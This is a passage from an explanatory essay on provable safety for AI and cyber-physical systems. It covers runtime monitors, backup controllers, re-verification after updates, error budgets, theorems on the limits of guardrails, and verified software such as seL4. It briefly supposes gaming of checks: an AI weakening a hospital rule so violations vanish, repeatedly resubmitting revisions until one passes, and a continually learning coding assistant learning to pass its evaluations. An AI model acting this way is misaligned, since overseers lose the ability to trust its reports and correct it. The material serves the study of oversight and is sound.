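Ammann claims only that the approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Ammann names electrical grids, supply chains and some research and development processes as good candidates.

Problems that depend on what individual people do are less suitable, unless their behaviour averages out, as it can on a power grid. If a million homes each use 1 kilowatt on average, and each home's use typically varies by 1 kilowatt independently of the others, the total of 1,000 megawatts typically varies by only 1 megawatt. But if half of the homes switch on a 2-kilowatt kettle at half-time in a football final, demand jumps by 1,000 megawatts, which would be practically impossible under a model that treats the homes as independent. Averaging also doesn't help when a system's safety depends on how one operator reacts to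 a message.

Ammann also doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. This excludes the AI systems most people use, along with threats like the misinformation Dickson worries about. Ammann responds that protecting power grids and other infrastructure would limit the damage that people or AI systems could do, even if no one can prove a chatbot safe.

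Ammann's version of the approach is also limited to AI that cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles through reasoning and simulation alone. An AI system that could do so might cause harm through effects that nobody knew to include in the model.

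## What can be done when the running system leaves its world model?

Some world models turn out to be wrong while the system is running. A runtime monitor compares incoming readings with what the world model allows and raises an alarm when they don't fit. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such a monitor for guaranteed safe AI, along with a trustworthy backup system, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, isn't safe.

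### What to monitor

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) reject monitoring either the safety rule or the invariant, because both alarms would come too late. For the car that must not pass an obstacle, an alarm on the safety rule would go off after the car had hit it. An alarm on the invariant, $d \geq v^2/2B$, would go off earlier, but by then the car could no longer stop in time.

The ModelPlex method monitors the proof's assumptions while the system runs. A safety proof shows that every run of the model is safe. If the model allows every step the sensors record, the real run is also a run of the model, and the proof covers it.

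Their main example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller reads the level $x$ and chooses a flow $f$ in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. Between readings, the level changes at the rate $f$. The controller must choose a flow between $-1$ and $(m-x)/\varepsilon$, so that the tank can't overflow before the next reading.

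To find the monitor, ModelPlex has a theorem prover work on the claim that some run of the model leads from the previous readings to the new ones. The prover can't settle this without the actual numbers. But it can eliminate the loop, the choice of flow and the differential equation, until only arithmetic is left. With a plus sign marking the new values and $t^+$ for the time since the last reading, the result is

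$$-1 \leq f^+ \leq \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \quad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \quad x \geq 0, \quad x^+ \geq 0, \quad 0 \leq t^+ \leq \varepsilon$$

The monitor consists of these conditions. The first checks the controller's choice, the second checks the physics, and the last checks that the controller ran on time.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the interval is 10 seconds and the level is 95 litres. The controller may set a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second, and it sets 0.4. Ten seconds later the level should be 99 litres. If the sensor reads 97, the monitor raises an alarm, although the tank is in no danger of overflowing. Two litres have gone somewhere the model doesn't include, perhaps through a leak, so the proof no longer applies.

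Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings passes, the current state is safe. This does not guarantee safety over the next ten seconds, so they add two more monitors. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valves and replaces a forbidden one with a safe one. A prediction monitor allows for a limited error in the model until the next check. If the real flow can differ from the chosen one by 0.1 litres per second, a flow of 0.5 could bring the tank to 101 litres, so only flows up to 0.4 pass. The error must be limited because no monitor could guarantee safety if the real system could depart from the model by any amount between two readings.

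Real pipes and gauges never satisfy the second condition exactly, so engineers build the expected errors into the model as ranges, prove that this wider model is safe, and derive the monitor from it.

An alarm can also expose an assumption that was never true. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Any real ball bounces lower each time, so it sets off a monitor built from this model, even one that allows for measurement error. The ball still stays below its starting height, so the alarm indicates a bad model rather than danger.

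The monitor is also a program and could contain bugs. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs down to the machine code and tried the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings match the model, which the monitors check.

### Proved monitors and anomaly detectors

Many monitoring tools have no proof behind them. An anomaly detector learns from recordings what normal operation looks like, scores new data by how unusual they are, and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a developer scores 999 ordinary car journeys and sets the threshold at the highest score. If the next journey takes place under the same conditions, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 1,000.

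That figure limits false alarms only while conditions stay the same. It doesn't measure how many dangerous journeys the detector would miss, since the recordings may contain none. By contrast, if a ModelPlex monitor raises no alarm and the sensors work as specified, the system is safe, but there is no limit on how often the monitor raises false alarms.

Anomaly detectors can work on data for which nobody has equations, such as camera images, so a detector might recognise a wet road before the car brakes. Proved monitors often need help interpreting such data. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that it is hard to guard a self-driving car without using machine learning to perceive the other vehicles. A proved rule about distances doesn't help if the perception system fails to detect a lorry. Bloomfield and Rushby consider proposals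 for guaranteed safe AI speculative and would rather put several layers of simpler, more varied guards around an AI system that nobody fully trusts.

If the world model includes probabilities, even a monitor derived from it may have to rely on statistics. The gauge on the roof tank sometimes falsely reads zero, so a zero never contradicts the model. Suppose the gauge reads 70 litres and then zero twice in a row. The family can't draw that much in two minutes, so both zeros must be false, and under the model, two false readings in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If the model is right, a monitor that switched the pump off at that point would do so wrongly at most about once in 19,000 years. If the gauge is stuck at zero, the monitor prevents a flood.

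### Does a real guarantee need a monitor?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks runtime monitoring is an excellent idea, but adds that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

The usual reply is that the proof guarantees safety only if the world behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks whether it does. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) likewise treats guarantees about behaviour as dependent on their assumptions remaining valid. Nora Ammann describes the monitor as an extra layer of defence in case the model and the world differ.

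A simple bound shows what the monitor adds. Let $p$ be the probability of harm within the model and $q$ the probability that the system leaves its model during the period. Let $c$ be the probability that the monitor and the backup deal with such a departure in time. The probability of harm is then at most

$$p + (1-c)\,q$$

If a model is wrong roughly once every million seconds, $q$ is about 8% over a day. With $c$ at 99%, the second term falls to 0.08%.

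But $c$ describes what happens outside the model, so the original proof can't establish it. Somebody has to estimate it from tests or prove it in a second, wider model, which could also be wrong. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that a system that needs a monitor has a weaker assurance than the word "guarantee" suggests.

### Backup controllers and recoverable states

After an alarm, a safe fallback has to take over. In a simplex architecture, an unverified main controller normally runs the system, and a trusted decision module switches to a backup controller when the main one is about to make the system unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

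In the original design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup is safe, which is difficult for complicated systems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Both controllers can be neural networks that nobody has verified. At every step:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition that can safely continue forever, such as a standstill.
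3. The decision module checks the whole plan against the world model. It simulates the plan if the model is deterministic, or computes all reachable states if it is not.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it had already stored.

A state is recoverable if a safe plan exists from it. Suppose the car is 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second, and the main controller requests half a second of acceleration. The backup's plan is to accelerate for that half second and then brake to a halt. This takes 54.35 metres, so the plan passes. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 metres a second with 49.75 metres left, and the main controller requests the same acceleration again. The new plan would need 59.15 metres, so the module rejects it and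 starts to brake under the stored plan, which needs only 44.1 metres.

The decision module never has to predict what the main controller will do after its next command, because a complete safe plan is already stored. Ammann therefore argues that verifying an advanced controller over a very short horizon can be enough. The plan itself must cover a much longer horizon, which in this case includes more than four seconds of braking.

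Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 aircraft that start around a circle and all fly towards its centre. The backup used neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu designed for two aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two passed within 175 feet of each other. The new design had to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, and the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with 15.

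Checking plans could be too slow outside a simulation. The laptop in the study simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new course every two seconds. Late checks wouldn't make the system unsafe, but it would spend much of its time following old plans.

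### What the backup still assumes

The safety theorem holds whatever commands the two controllers produce, provided that the initial plan is safe, the decision module is correct and the model of the system is accurate. On the wet road, the module would approve a plan that requires harder braking than the car can achieve. Because the architecture protects only against a bad controller, a monitor is still necessary to detect a bad model.

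If a backup system takes over after a monitor's alarm, its safety proof no longer applies either if it uses the world model that has just failed. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the backup its own world model with weaker assumptions, and a smaller specification to meet. The main system might have to obey all the traffic rules, while the backup only has to stop without hitting anything.

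Weaker assumptions restrict the system even when nothing goes wrong. If the backup controller assumes braking is as weak as on a wet road, the car must keep enough distance to stop with that braking, even when the road is dry. The main controller can assume better braking to improve comfort or efficiency, but not to decide how much distance to keep.

### Guarantees with an expiry date

A guarantee can also have a time limit, as in Ammann's idea of a system that shuts down unless somebody verifies it for the next period. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a switch to a safe mode.

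The bound for the roof tank holds for one day if the tank starts with at most 80 litres. At midnight, the controller could leave the pump off until the gauge has shown 80 litres or less twice in a row. The next day's bound would then apply, and the tank couldn't overflow while the pump was off.

A shorter period is often easier to verify because uncertainty has less time to grow. If differences between states grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, a centimetre of uncertainty becomes 220 metres in ten seconds but only 7 centimetres in two.

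Verification takes time too, and the verifier has to start from a measurement made before the new period begins. If it needs $V$ seconds and each period lasts $H$ seconds, the uncertainty in metres at the end of the period is

$$0.01 \times e^{V+H}$$

With a single verifier, $H$ can't be shorter than $V$, or the next proof won't be ready in time. A verifier that needs one second can therefore keep the uncertainty down to 7 centimetres, while one that needs five seconds can't get it below 220 metres. The proof also has to cover the time it takes to reach the safe mode, which for a fast car is several seconds of braking.

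Frequent renewals create more chances for an unnecessary stop. Renewing every two seconds means 43,200 renewals a day, so if the verifier misses its deadline once in 1,000 runs, the system will enter its safe mode about 43 times a day. If a person has to approve each renewal, periods of a few seconds are too short.

Renewing a proof doesn't correct the model, so each renewal should also depend on new evidence, such as a recent brake test or a period without monitor alarms.

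### Late alarms and hidden variables

The car on the wet road shows that a monitor can raise a correct alarm too late. Gentle braking doesn't reveal the water, because the tyres can slow the car by 1 metre per second squared on a wet or dry road. The monitor can detect the water only when the car brakes hard. After half a second of hard braking from 21 metres a second, the car's speed should be 18.5 but is 19.5, and the monitor raises an alarm. By then the car is 34 metres from the obstacle and needs 63 to stop. The fallback doesn't help, because it is to brake and the car is already braking.

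*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves separate results for bad commands and for physical behavior that departs from the model. A fallback can replace a bad command before it has any effect. When the physical behavior departs from the model, the theorem guarantees recovery only if the fallback takes over at the moment the departure begins and the system then follows the model again. A monitor that relies on measurements detects the departure after it has begun, so the designer needs a safety margin to cover the delay.

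Sensor error makes the delay longer. If a sensor measures another aircraft's constant speed to within 0.1 units, two correct readings can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings therefore has to accept any change up to that size, so the true speed can drift a little at every step without an alarm. In an example from the 2018 paper, the speed starts to drift at step 6 and the monitor detects it at step 8.

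A monitor that keeps a history of readings can catch violations that the simpler check misses. If the readings so far are 0.58, 0.44 and 0.50, each accurate to within 0.1, a constant true speed must lie between 0.48 and 0.54. A fourth reading of 0.66 would be close enough to the third to pass the simpler check, but it would put the speed between 0.56 and 0.76. No constant speed fits all four readings, so the monitor raises an alarm.

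Mitsch and Platzer also tested their monitors in simulation. With sensor error, the monitors detected 81% of violations in the aircraft example, 93% in a water tank and 98% in a train control system. Only the water tank monitor raised false alarms, which made up 6% of its alarms. The aircraft monitor missed some gradual drift at first but caught it while the fallback could still recover.

These results assume that the sensors stay within their stated error. Suppose the roof tank's gauge sticks at 70 litres instead of zero. The pump stays on, and the constant reading could mean that the family is drawing water exactly as fast as the pump delivers it. A monitor that checks only whether the readings are possible will therefore never raise an alarm, and if nobody is drawing water, the tank overflows within six minutes. Allowing a wide range for the family's water use makes the proof more robust,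 but it also makes a broken gauge harder to detect. A second gauge or a flow meter would reveal the fault.

Engineers can sometimes estimate a hidden quantity from others they can measure. Gopinath, who worked on such estimators for aircraft and other machines, notes that noise and model errors limit their accuracy. The system needs enough information about its state, with a reliable margin of error, to intervene when necessary.

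### When there is no safe state

All of these methods need a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. In the F-16 tests, the first stored plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles forever. This is permanently safe in the simulation, which doesn't model fuel, but real aircraft would be safe only until their fuel ran out. Mehmood and colleagues suggest circling as a way to give people time to intervene.

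Some systems cause harm when they stop. A ventilator that shuts down after an alarm can kill the patient, and a grid controller that disconnects a city leaves its hospitals on emergency generators. Designers of such systems have to provide a safe fallback before deployment, such as a second ventilator, a manual mode with trained staff, or enough battery power to last until someone finds the fault.

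## Does a guarantee survive changes to the system, its surroundings or its specification?

Over years of service, developers retrain a verified system's controller, people around the system change their habits, and the owner rewrites the rules. The old proof is still correct after such a change, but it may no longer apply to the system in use.

### A sequence of versions

The life of such a system is a sequence of versions. Version $k$ has a controller $\pi_k$, a world model $m_k$ and a specification $\psi_k$, together with a proof that connects them and the assumptions behind that proof. A change to any of these starts version $k+1$. For systems with learned parts, Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, also counts the training data, the model's weights, its prompts and the software environment, because each of them can affect behaviour. Alenezi's aim for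 the whole lifecycle is

$$\text{for all } t: \quad c_t \in \mathcal{A}(S_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the version running at time $t$, $S_t$ is the specification in force at that time, and $\mathcal{A}(S_t)$ is the set of versions that meet it.

Proving each version of a system safe doesn't prove that switching between them is safe. Suppose a car's controller assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 5 metres per second squared, and an update assumes only 3. At 20 metres per second, the old invariant requires at least 40 metres to the next obstacle and the new one requires 66.7. If the car installs the update while it is 50 metres from an obstacle, the old proof covers its state but the new one doesn't. The simple remedy is to install updates while the car is parked, since a stationary car satisfies both invariants.

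If every switch from version $k$ to version $k+1$ happens in a state that belongs to the invariants of both versions, the system stays safe through any number of updates, as long as each version's assumptions hold while it runs. The reasoning is the same as for a single invariant, with the switch treated as one more kind of step.

### When the controller changes

A retrained controller rarely requires a completely new proof. In Teuber and colleagues' method, the proof about how aircraft move still holds after retraining, and only the check of the network's actions has to be rerun. In the black-box simplex design, where a trusted module checks every plan, the main controller can change without a new proof because the safety theorem doesn't depend on that controller.

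An old certificate may also hold for a new controller. In the heated room, any deviation from 20 degrees shrinks by 10% each hour, disturbances shift the temperature by up to half a degree, and the temperature stays between 15 and 25 degrees. If a new controller removes 15% of the deviation, a room at 25 degrees is at most $20 + 0.85 \times 5 + 0.5 = 24.75$ an hour later, so the old limits still hold. If the new controller removes only 5%, the room can reach 25.25 degrees and the old certificate fails. The engineer then has to find new limits, which are 10 and 30 degrees. Incremental re-verification means reusing whatever the change didn't affect and searching again only where the old certificate fails.

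Contracts between components keep changes local in the same way. If a neighbouring room gets a new heater but stays between 15 and 25 degrees, the proof for the first room still holds. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want developers to keep such contracts under version control and revise them along with the model, its data and its operating domain. They list certification over the whole lifecycle as an open challenge.

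A designer can prepare for small updates. If the room's proof allows disturbances of 0.5 degrees and the weather never causes more than 0.4, the proof also covers any new controller that shifts the next temperature by at most 0.1 degrees. The designer has to measure that shift from the verified version, not the previous one, because 20 updates that each add 0.01 degrees would total 0.2.

### Safe policy improvement

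A new controller can meet its safety specification and still be worse than the old one. Safe policy improvement methods guard against this. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes how they keep a set of world models that all fit the data and accept a new policy only if they can certify an improvement under every model.

Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. Suppose its usual route takes 60 seconds, while a shortcut takes 40 seconds when it is clear and 120 when a forklift is in the way. The robot finds the shortcut blocked on 2 of 20 trial runs. At that rate the shortcut would average 48 seconds, so an ordinary learning algorithm would switch to it. But with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, the upper limit at 95% confidence, and the average would then be about 63 seconds.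 Safe policy improvement therefore keeps the old route. If the shortcut were blocked on 20 of 200 runs, the upper limit would fall to about 14% and the corresponding average to 51 seconds, so the method would accept the change.

The guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if the old robot hits a worker once a year, a new one that does the same still meets it. The methods also need a lot of data and, according to Delgrange, don't scale to large state spaces. Recent work has extended the theory to deep learning but has not produced practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

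### When the environment drifts

A change in the environment can invalidate a guarantee even when no file in the system changes, as the wet road did for the braking car. How much work the engineer then has to do depends on how the proof was written. A family that starts taking longer showers needs no new proof for its water tank as long as it still draws at most 10 litres a minute. The car's proof holds for every positive braking rate $B$, so if the brakes wear, the engineer only has to put a smaller value of $B$ into the rule. A new kind of behaviour, such as an aircraft that climbs when the model allows only level flight, can require a new proof or even a new controller.

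Even when the proof still holds, the evidence needs renewing, because a test of last year's brakes shows little about this year's. Delgrange's research agenda, which has not been built into a working system, treats verification as continuous calibration. As data arrive, the system would re-estimate how far its world model may be wrong and how much safety margin is left. If warehouse traffic shifts and the margin gets too small, the verifier would reject risky updates or send the robot to collect more data.

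### When people react to the system

Drift is harder to handle when the system causes it, for example when human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. A world model can include a driver who swerves when the car brakes, because the next state in the model can depend on the car's action. It can include habits that form over months only if the state also records what drivers have learned.

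If the world model leaves out how people react to the system, their behaviour can keep invalidating each new proof. Suppose a car can cope with drivers who cut in front of it if they leave at least $c$ metres. Drivers notice how forgiving the car is, and in time they leave as little as $6 + c/2$ metres. The developer proves the first version safe for 20 metres, because nobody has yet left less. A year later drivers leave 16. The developer proves a new version safe for 16, and drivers go down to 14, then 13, then 12.5 as further versions are released. Each proof is correct under its assumption about drivers, but their reaction to the new version then makes that assumption false. A developer who includes the reaction in the world model can calculate that the gap settles at 12 metres and design for 12 from the start.

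Nobody knows the real formula, and data collected before the release can't show how people will react to a car they have never encountered. Allowing every physically possible manoeuvre doesn't solve the problem, because a driver could then cut in with no gap and brake, and the car couldn't avoid a collision.

### When the specification changes

If a new specification permits everything the old one did, the old proof is enough. A stricter specification needs a proof only of the added requirements. For example, the room that stays between 15 and 25 degrees already meets a new upper limit of 25.5, but it can't meet a new lower limit of 16 without better heating.

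It is harder to say what happens to duties that the system has taken on but not yet fulfilled. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) gives the example of a hospital monitor. A rule might require staff to record an intervention within three time steps of a low-oxygen alarm in at least 90% of cases. If the ward changes, the rule may no longer fit, so an AI component suggests revisions. A separate program, the governor, decides whether a revision takes effect, because the AI could eliminate all violations by weakening the rule.

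Lanotte's governor checks each alarm against the version of the rule that was in force when the alarm went off. If that version allowed eight steps and a nurse responds after six, the response counts as a success, even if a three-step rule has since replaced it. Otherwise, the same events could count as success or failure depending on when somebody changed the rule, and a late response could become acceptable after the fact. The drawback is that a stricter rule doesn't protect patients whose alarms are already sounding. A hospital that tightens a rule because it was dangerous would also have to create a new duty for those patients.

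The designer also sets a protected core that no revision can change. It consists of the alarms that always count, such as those a clinical protocol marks as critical, and a response that is always required. Two adjustable parts add further alarms and further requirements on the response, and a revision may change at most one of them. It may also change the time window and the required success rate, within limits the designer set in advance.

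These rules don't ensure that the revised specification works in practice, so the governor tests it on new alarms before activating it. In a simulated case with 30,000 alarms, the AI suggested extending the window from three steps to eight. Staff met the new rule in 95.3% of all cases but in only 60.8% of the critical ones, which made up about a tenth of the total. A governor that checked only the overall rate approved the revision after 3,321 alarms, but Lanotte's governor, which also requires 90% for the critical alarms, never approved it. In another simulation, the AI repeatedly revised a specification over 100 separate histories. The simpler governor activated a revision while the success rate for protected cases was below 90% in 27 of them, and Lanotte's governor did so in none.

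The extra check can take a long time. With the margin for error in one of Lanotte's examples, the governor needs 928 critical alarms to confirm a 90% success rate, even if staff handle every one correctly. If 1% of alarms are critical, that means waiting for about 92,800 alarms. The result also applies to later alarms only if conditions on the ward stay the same.

### Error budgets

A governor that decides from samples will sometimes approve a version it should have rejected. Alenezi calls the governor's check sound at level $\delta$ if it accepts an unacceptable version with probability at most $\delta$. Even when $\delta$ is small, the risk of a wrongful approval grows with the number of updates. If each of 100 updates has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrongful approval is 63%.

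An error budget limits the total. The designer chooses a lifetime limit, such as 0.01, and allows update $k$ a chance of wrongful approval of at most

$$\delta_k = 0.01 \times \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so these chances add up to at most 0.01, however many updates there are. The errors don't have to be independent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

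Any other sequence with a finite sum would work too, such as one that starts at 0.005 and halves with every update. The choice affects how much evidence later updates need. If a developer wants to show that an error rate is below 1 in 1,000, and no errors occur in testing, the number of independent tests required is $\ln(1/\delta_k)/0.001$:

| Update | Allowed chance, $1/k^2$ rule | Tests needed | Allowed chance, halving rule | Tests needed |
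|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 5,100 | 0.005 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 9,700 | 0.00001 | 11,500 |
| 100 | 0.0000006 | 14,300 | Below $10^{-32}$ | 73,900 |

The hundredth update needs less than three times as many tests as the first under the $1/k^2$ rule, and about 14 times as many under the halving rule.

Testing the same data repeatedly also uses up the error budget. Lanotte simulated a rule with a true success rate of 89.9%, just below the required 90%. When the governor repeated a standard test as results came in, although the test is valid only for a single look, it wrongly approved the rule in 190 of 1,000 runs. Two tests that spread their error budget over all the looks never approved it. However, such tests take longer to approve good revisions. For a rule with a true success rate of 98%, the repeated standard test needed a median of 54 results. A budgeted test that assumes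 independent results needed 240, and Lanotte's, which doesn't assume this, needed 1,461.

The budget must also include rejected candidates. If an AI can submit revisions until one passes, every attempt is another chance for a bad one to get through. Lanotte therefore allows one attempt per version, so a candidate that never passes can block all further revisions. A gate that requires a valid proof doesn't need a budget for the logic, but it still needs one for measured assumptions such as the braking rate.

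### Models that learn while people use them

All of this assumes that updates are separate events that somebody can check. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) considers what happens if they aren't. Developers of large language models now train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, so the evaluation remains valid until the next release. The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever a user accepts or corrects a suggestion. Many users who object to its refusals have good reasons, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months, the safety report no longer describes the model in use. Constant re-evaluation might not solve this, because CodeBot could learn from the tests how to pass them. As of January 2026, according to the essay, continual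 learning at scale had not reached frontier models.

The argument applies to any proof about one set of weights. But a proof can treat the weights as part of the system's state and cover every value they could take. This is easy for a controller whose actions all pass through a verified filter, because the filter works whatever the weights are. The proof for CodeBot would have to cover everything users could teach it, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network. The essay suggests separating stable components that handle safety from others that keep learning, but in today's language models the same weights do both.

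The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests logging what a model learns, giving evaluations an expiry date, and re-evaluating a model that has moved too far from its tested state. For a proof to remain valid, that distance has to be measured in behaviour, like the 0.1 degrees that the heated room could tolerate, because a small change in a network's weights can reverse a decision.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes keeping the evidence up to date automatically. The scheme links each safety claim to a cryptographic fingerprint of the file it describes and to the test conditions. If the file changes, its fingerprint no longer matches. Rules determine what happens to a claim when developers build something new from the file. For example, when they train a model on a dataset, a yes-or-no claim that the dataset contains no personal data becomes a measured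 score for how well the model resists leaking its training data. A release goes ahead only if all the required claims are in place.

The rules themselves need proof, though. Zhao suggests that if two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, a cautious score for the combined system is the lower one, 0.6. But if each score is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right, and the system is right only when both models are, the system's score could be as low as 0.4.

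For a system with a proved guarantee, such a record would also need to include the date of the latest evidence for each assumption, the amount of the error budget already used, and any duties still pending under older rules.

### Theorems about systems that change themselves

Some researchers argue that no amount of record-keeping can work, because mathematics rules out lasting guarantees for advanced AI. Most of these arguments build on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to programs written in a language that can express any computation. Python and JavaScript are such languages, so no tool can determine for every possible agent written in them whether it will break a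 rule about its behaviour.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this to fixed systems and to systems that modify themselves. For fixed systems, the paper combines Rice's theorem with two other limits. The first is that an algorithm can check any single finite system, but in the worst case this may take too long to be practical. The second is that no algorithm, however much time it has, can correctly decide every claim of the form "this holds in all finite systems".

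The theorem about self-modification concerns an update rule that turns every program into a successor. It assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never gives an answer counts as unsafe and is still unsafe after the update. It also assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe.

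Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program known to be safe will still be safe after an update, and that only a system that has stopped changing can therefore have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update makes it answer only the input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe when updated, which is trivial to predict.

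The conclusion does hold for some other update rules. Suppose an update makes a program hang once it reaches the first input for which the old version would have output a zero. Deciding whether a safe program stays safe then means deciding whether the old version ever outputs a zero, and no algorithm can do that for every program. But developers can avoid such rules. If a system installs a new version only when a checker has accepted a proof of its safety, and otherwise keeps the old one, no update turns a safe program into an unsafe one. The theorem then doesn't apply, even if the system keeps changing forever. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that developers can restrict the permitted updates or stop the system for re-certification, but says that doing so reduces flexibility or availability.

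Another theorem in the paper covers verifiers that observe only finitely many behaviours of each version and approve any version that behaves well in all of them. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of versions that it always approves, even though each one misbehaves in a case the verifier didn't observe. This supports the worry about CodeBot, whose evaluators also see only finitely many answers. The theorem doesn't apply to proof checkers, because a proof like the car's covers infinitely many states without the checker observing any of them.

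### The proof that NIST announced

In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand all prompts designed to defeat it. NIST compared the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that some true statements in mathematics cannot be proved within a given set of rules.

The theorem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is narrower. It assumes that a policy forbids infinitely many prompts and that a checker looks for proofs of statements about them. Under these assumptions, there is always a true statement that the checker cannot prove. The statement is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is longer than $n$", where $x$ is a forbidden prompt, so it is about how far the prompt can be compressed. If the checker could prove such a statement for a very large $n$, a short program could search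 for the first prompt with a proven statement and output it. That program would be shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement. A second version of the theorem covers prompts of limited length.

This argument does not show that any forbidden prompt gets past the guardrails. For example, a one-line filter can catch every prompt that contains the word "bomb". The theorem still applies to a policy that forbids exactly those prompts, because there are infinitely many of them and no checker can prove how incompressible the long, random ones are.

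Real policies depend on what a prompt means, and attackers regularly get past real guardrails. The evidence for this comes from their attacks, not from the theorem, and it is enough to support NIST's practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails against them and prepare to recover quickly when one succeeds.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a language model that can produce every possible string. They prove that a filter can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. No such algorithm exists for a policy that forbids every program that would perform a harmful action when run, so any filter that blocks all of those programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

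Amer and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. A perfect guard exists in principle for such a model, though it may be impractical to find or run. The theorem also doesn't show that guards often make mistakes. For any given pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost nothing else.

### Systems built to be verified

The usual reply to these theorems is that they concern arbitrary programs, while engineers can choose which programs to build. Amer and colleagues agree that their results are compatible with proofs about particular systems, such as a verified operating-system kernel. They also show how a change of design can avoid the problem. Although no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will delete a file, a monitor that intercepts each action before it happens can block all deletions without interfering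 with anything else. Similarly, according to *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), developers can guarantee by design that every action passes through a checked boundary, but no algorithm can judge in general whether an output is correct.

The same reply applies to updates. If the verifier can't determine whether a new version is safe, the system keeps the old one. This means it misses some good updates, but the theorems don't make it unsafe.

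The reply is weaker where the harm doesn't come from a listed action. If a chatbot does damage by what it tells people, sending its messages through a checked boundary doesn't help, because something still has to judge each message. Large neural networks are also not built to be verified. Developers train them for ability and then look for a filter to put around them, an approach that works when the network controls a car's brakes but not when it gives advice.

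Keeping the old version is also safe only as long as its world model still holds. A car built for drivers who leave a 20-metre gap isn't safe among drivers who leave 16 metres. If the verifier can't approve a replacement, the owner has to take the car off the road.

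## What has been verified so far, and what do the results not cover?

Most of the best verification results are for software designed to be verified. A well-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel that controls which memory and devices each program may use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code behave only as the specification allows. The work took about 20 person-years, almost half of which went into tools and libraries, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long.

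The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language work correctly. It also assumed a correct compiler until later work checked the machine code. The specification doesn't cover how long operations take, so one program might still learn another's secrets by timing those operations.

### A verified helicopter under attack

The US defence research agency DARPA tested whether software with such proofs could resist real attackers. Its HACMS programme put seL4 and other verified components on several vehicles, including a quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers were given access to one part of the helicopter's computers but couldn't get from there to the software that flies it. Ammann takes this as evidence that verified security is possible in principle, since the components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including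 a helicopter with people aboard. But the method didn't spread, because the effort of writing proofs grew too fast with the size of the system.

The attackers tested separation, which keeps a hacked camera from taking over the flight controls. Even perfect separation doesn't stop a helicopter's own flight software from steering it into a hill.

### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

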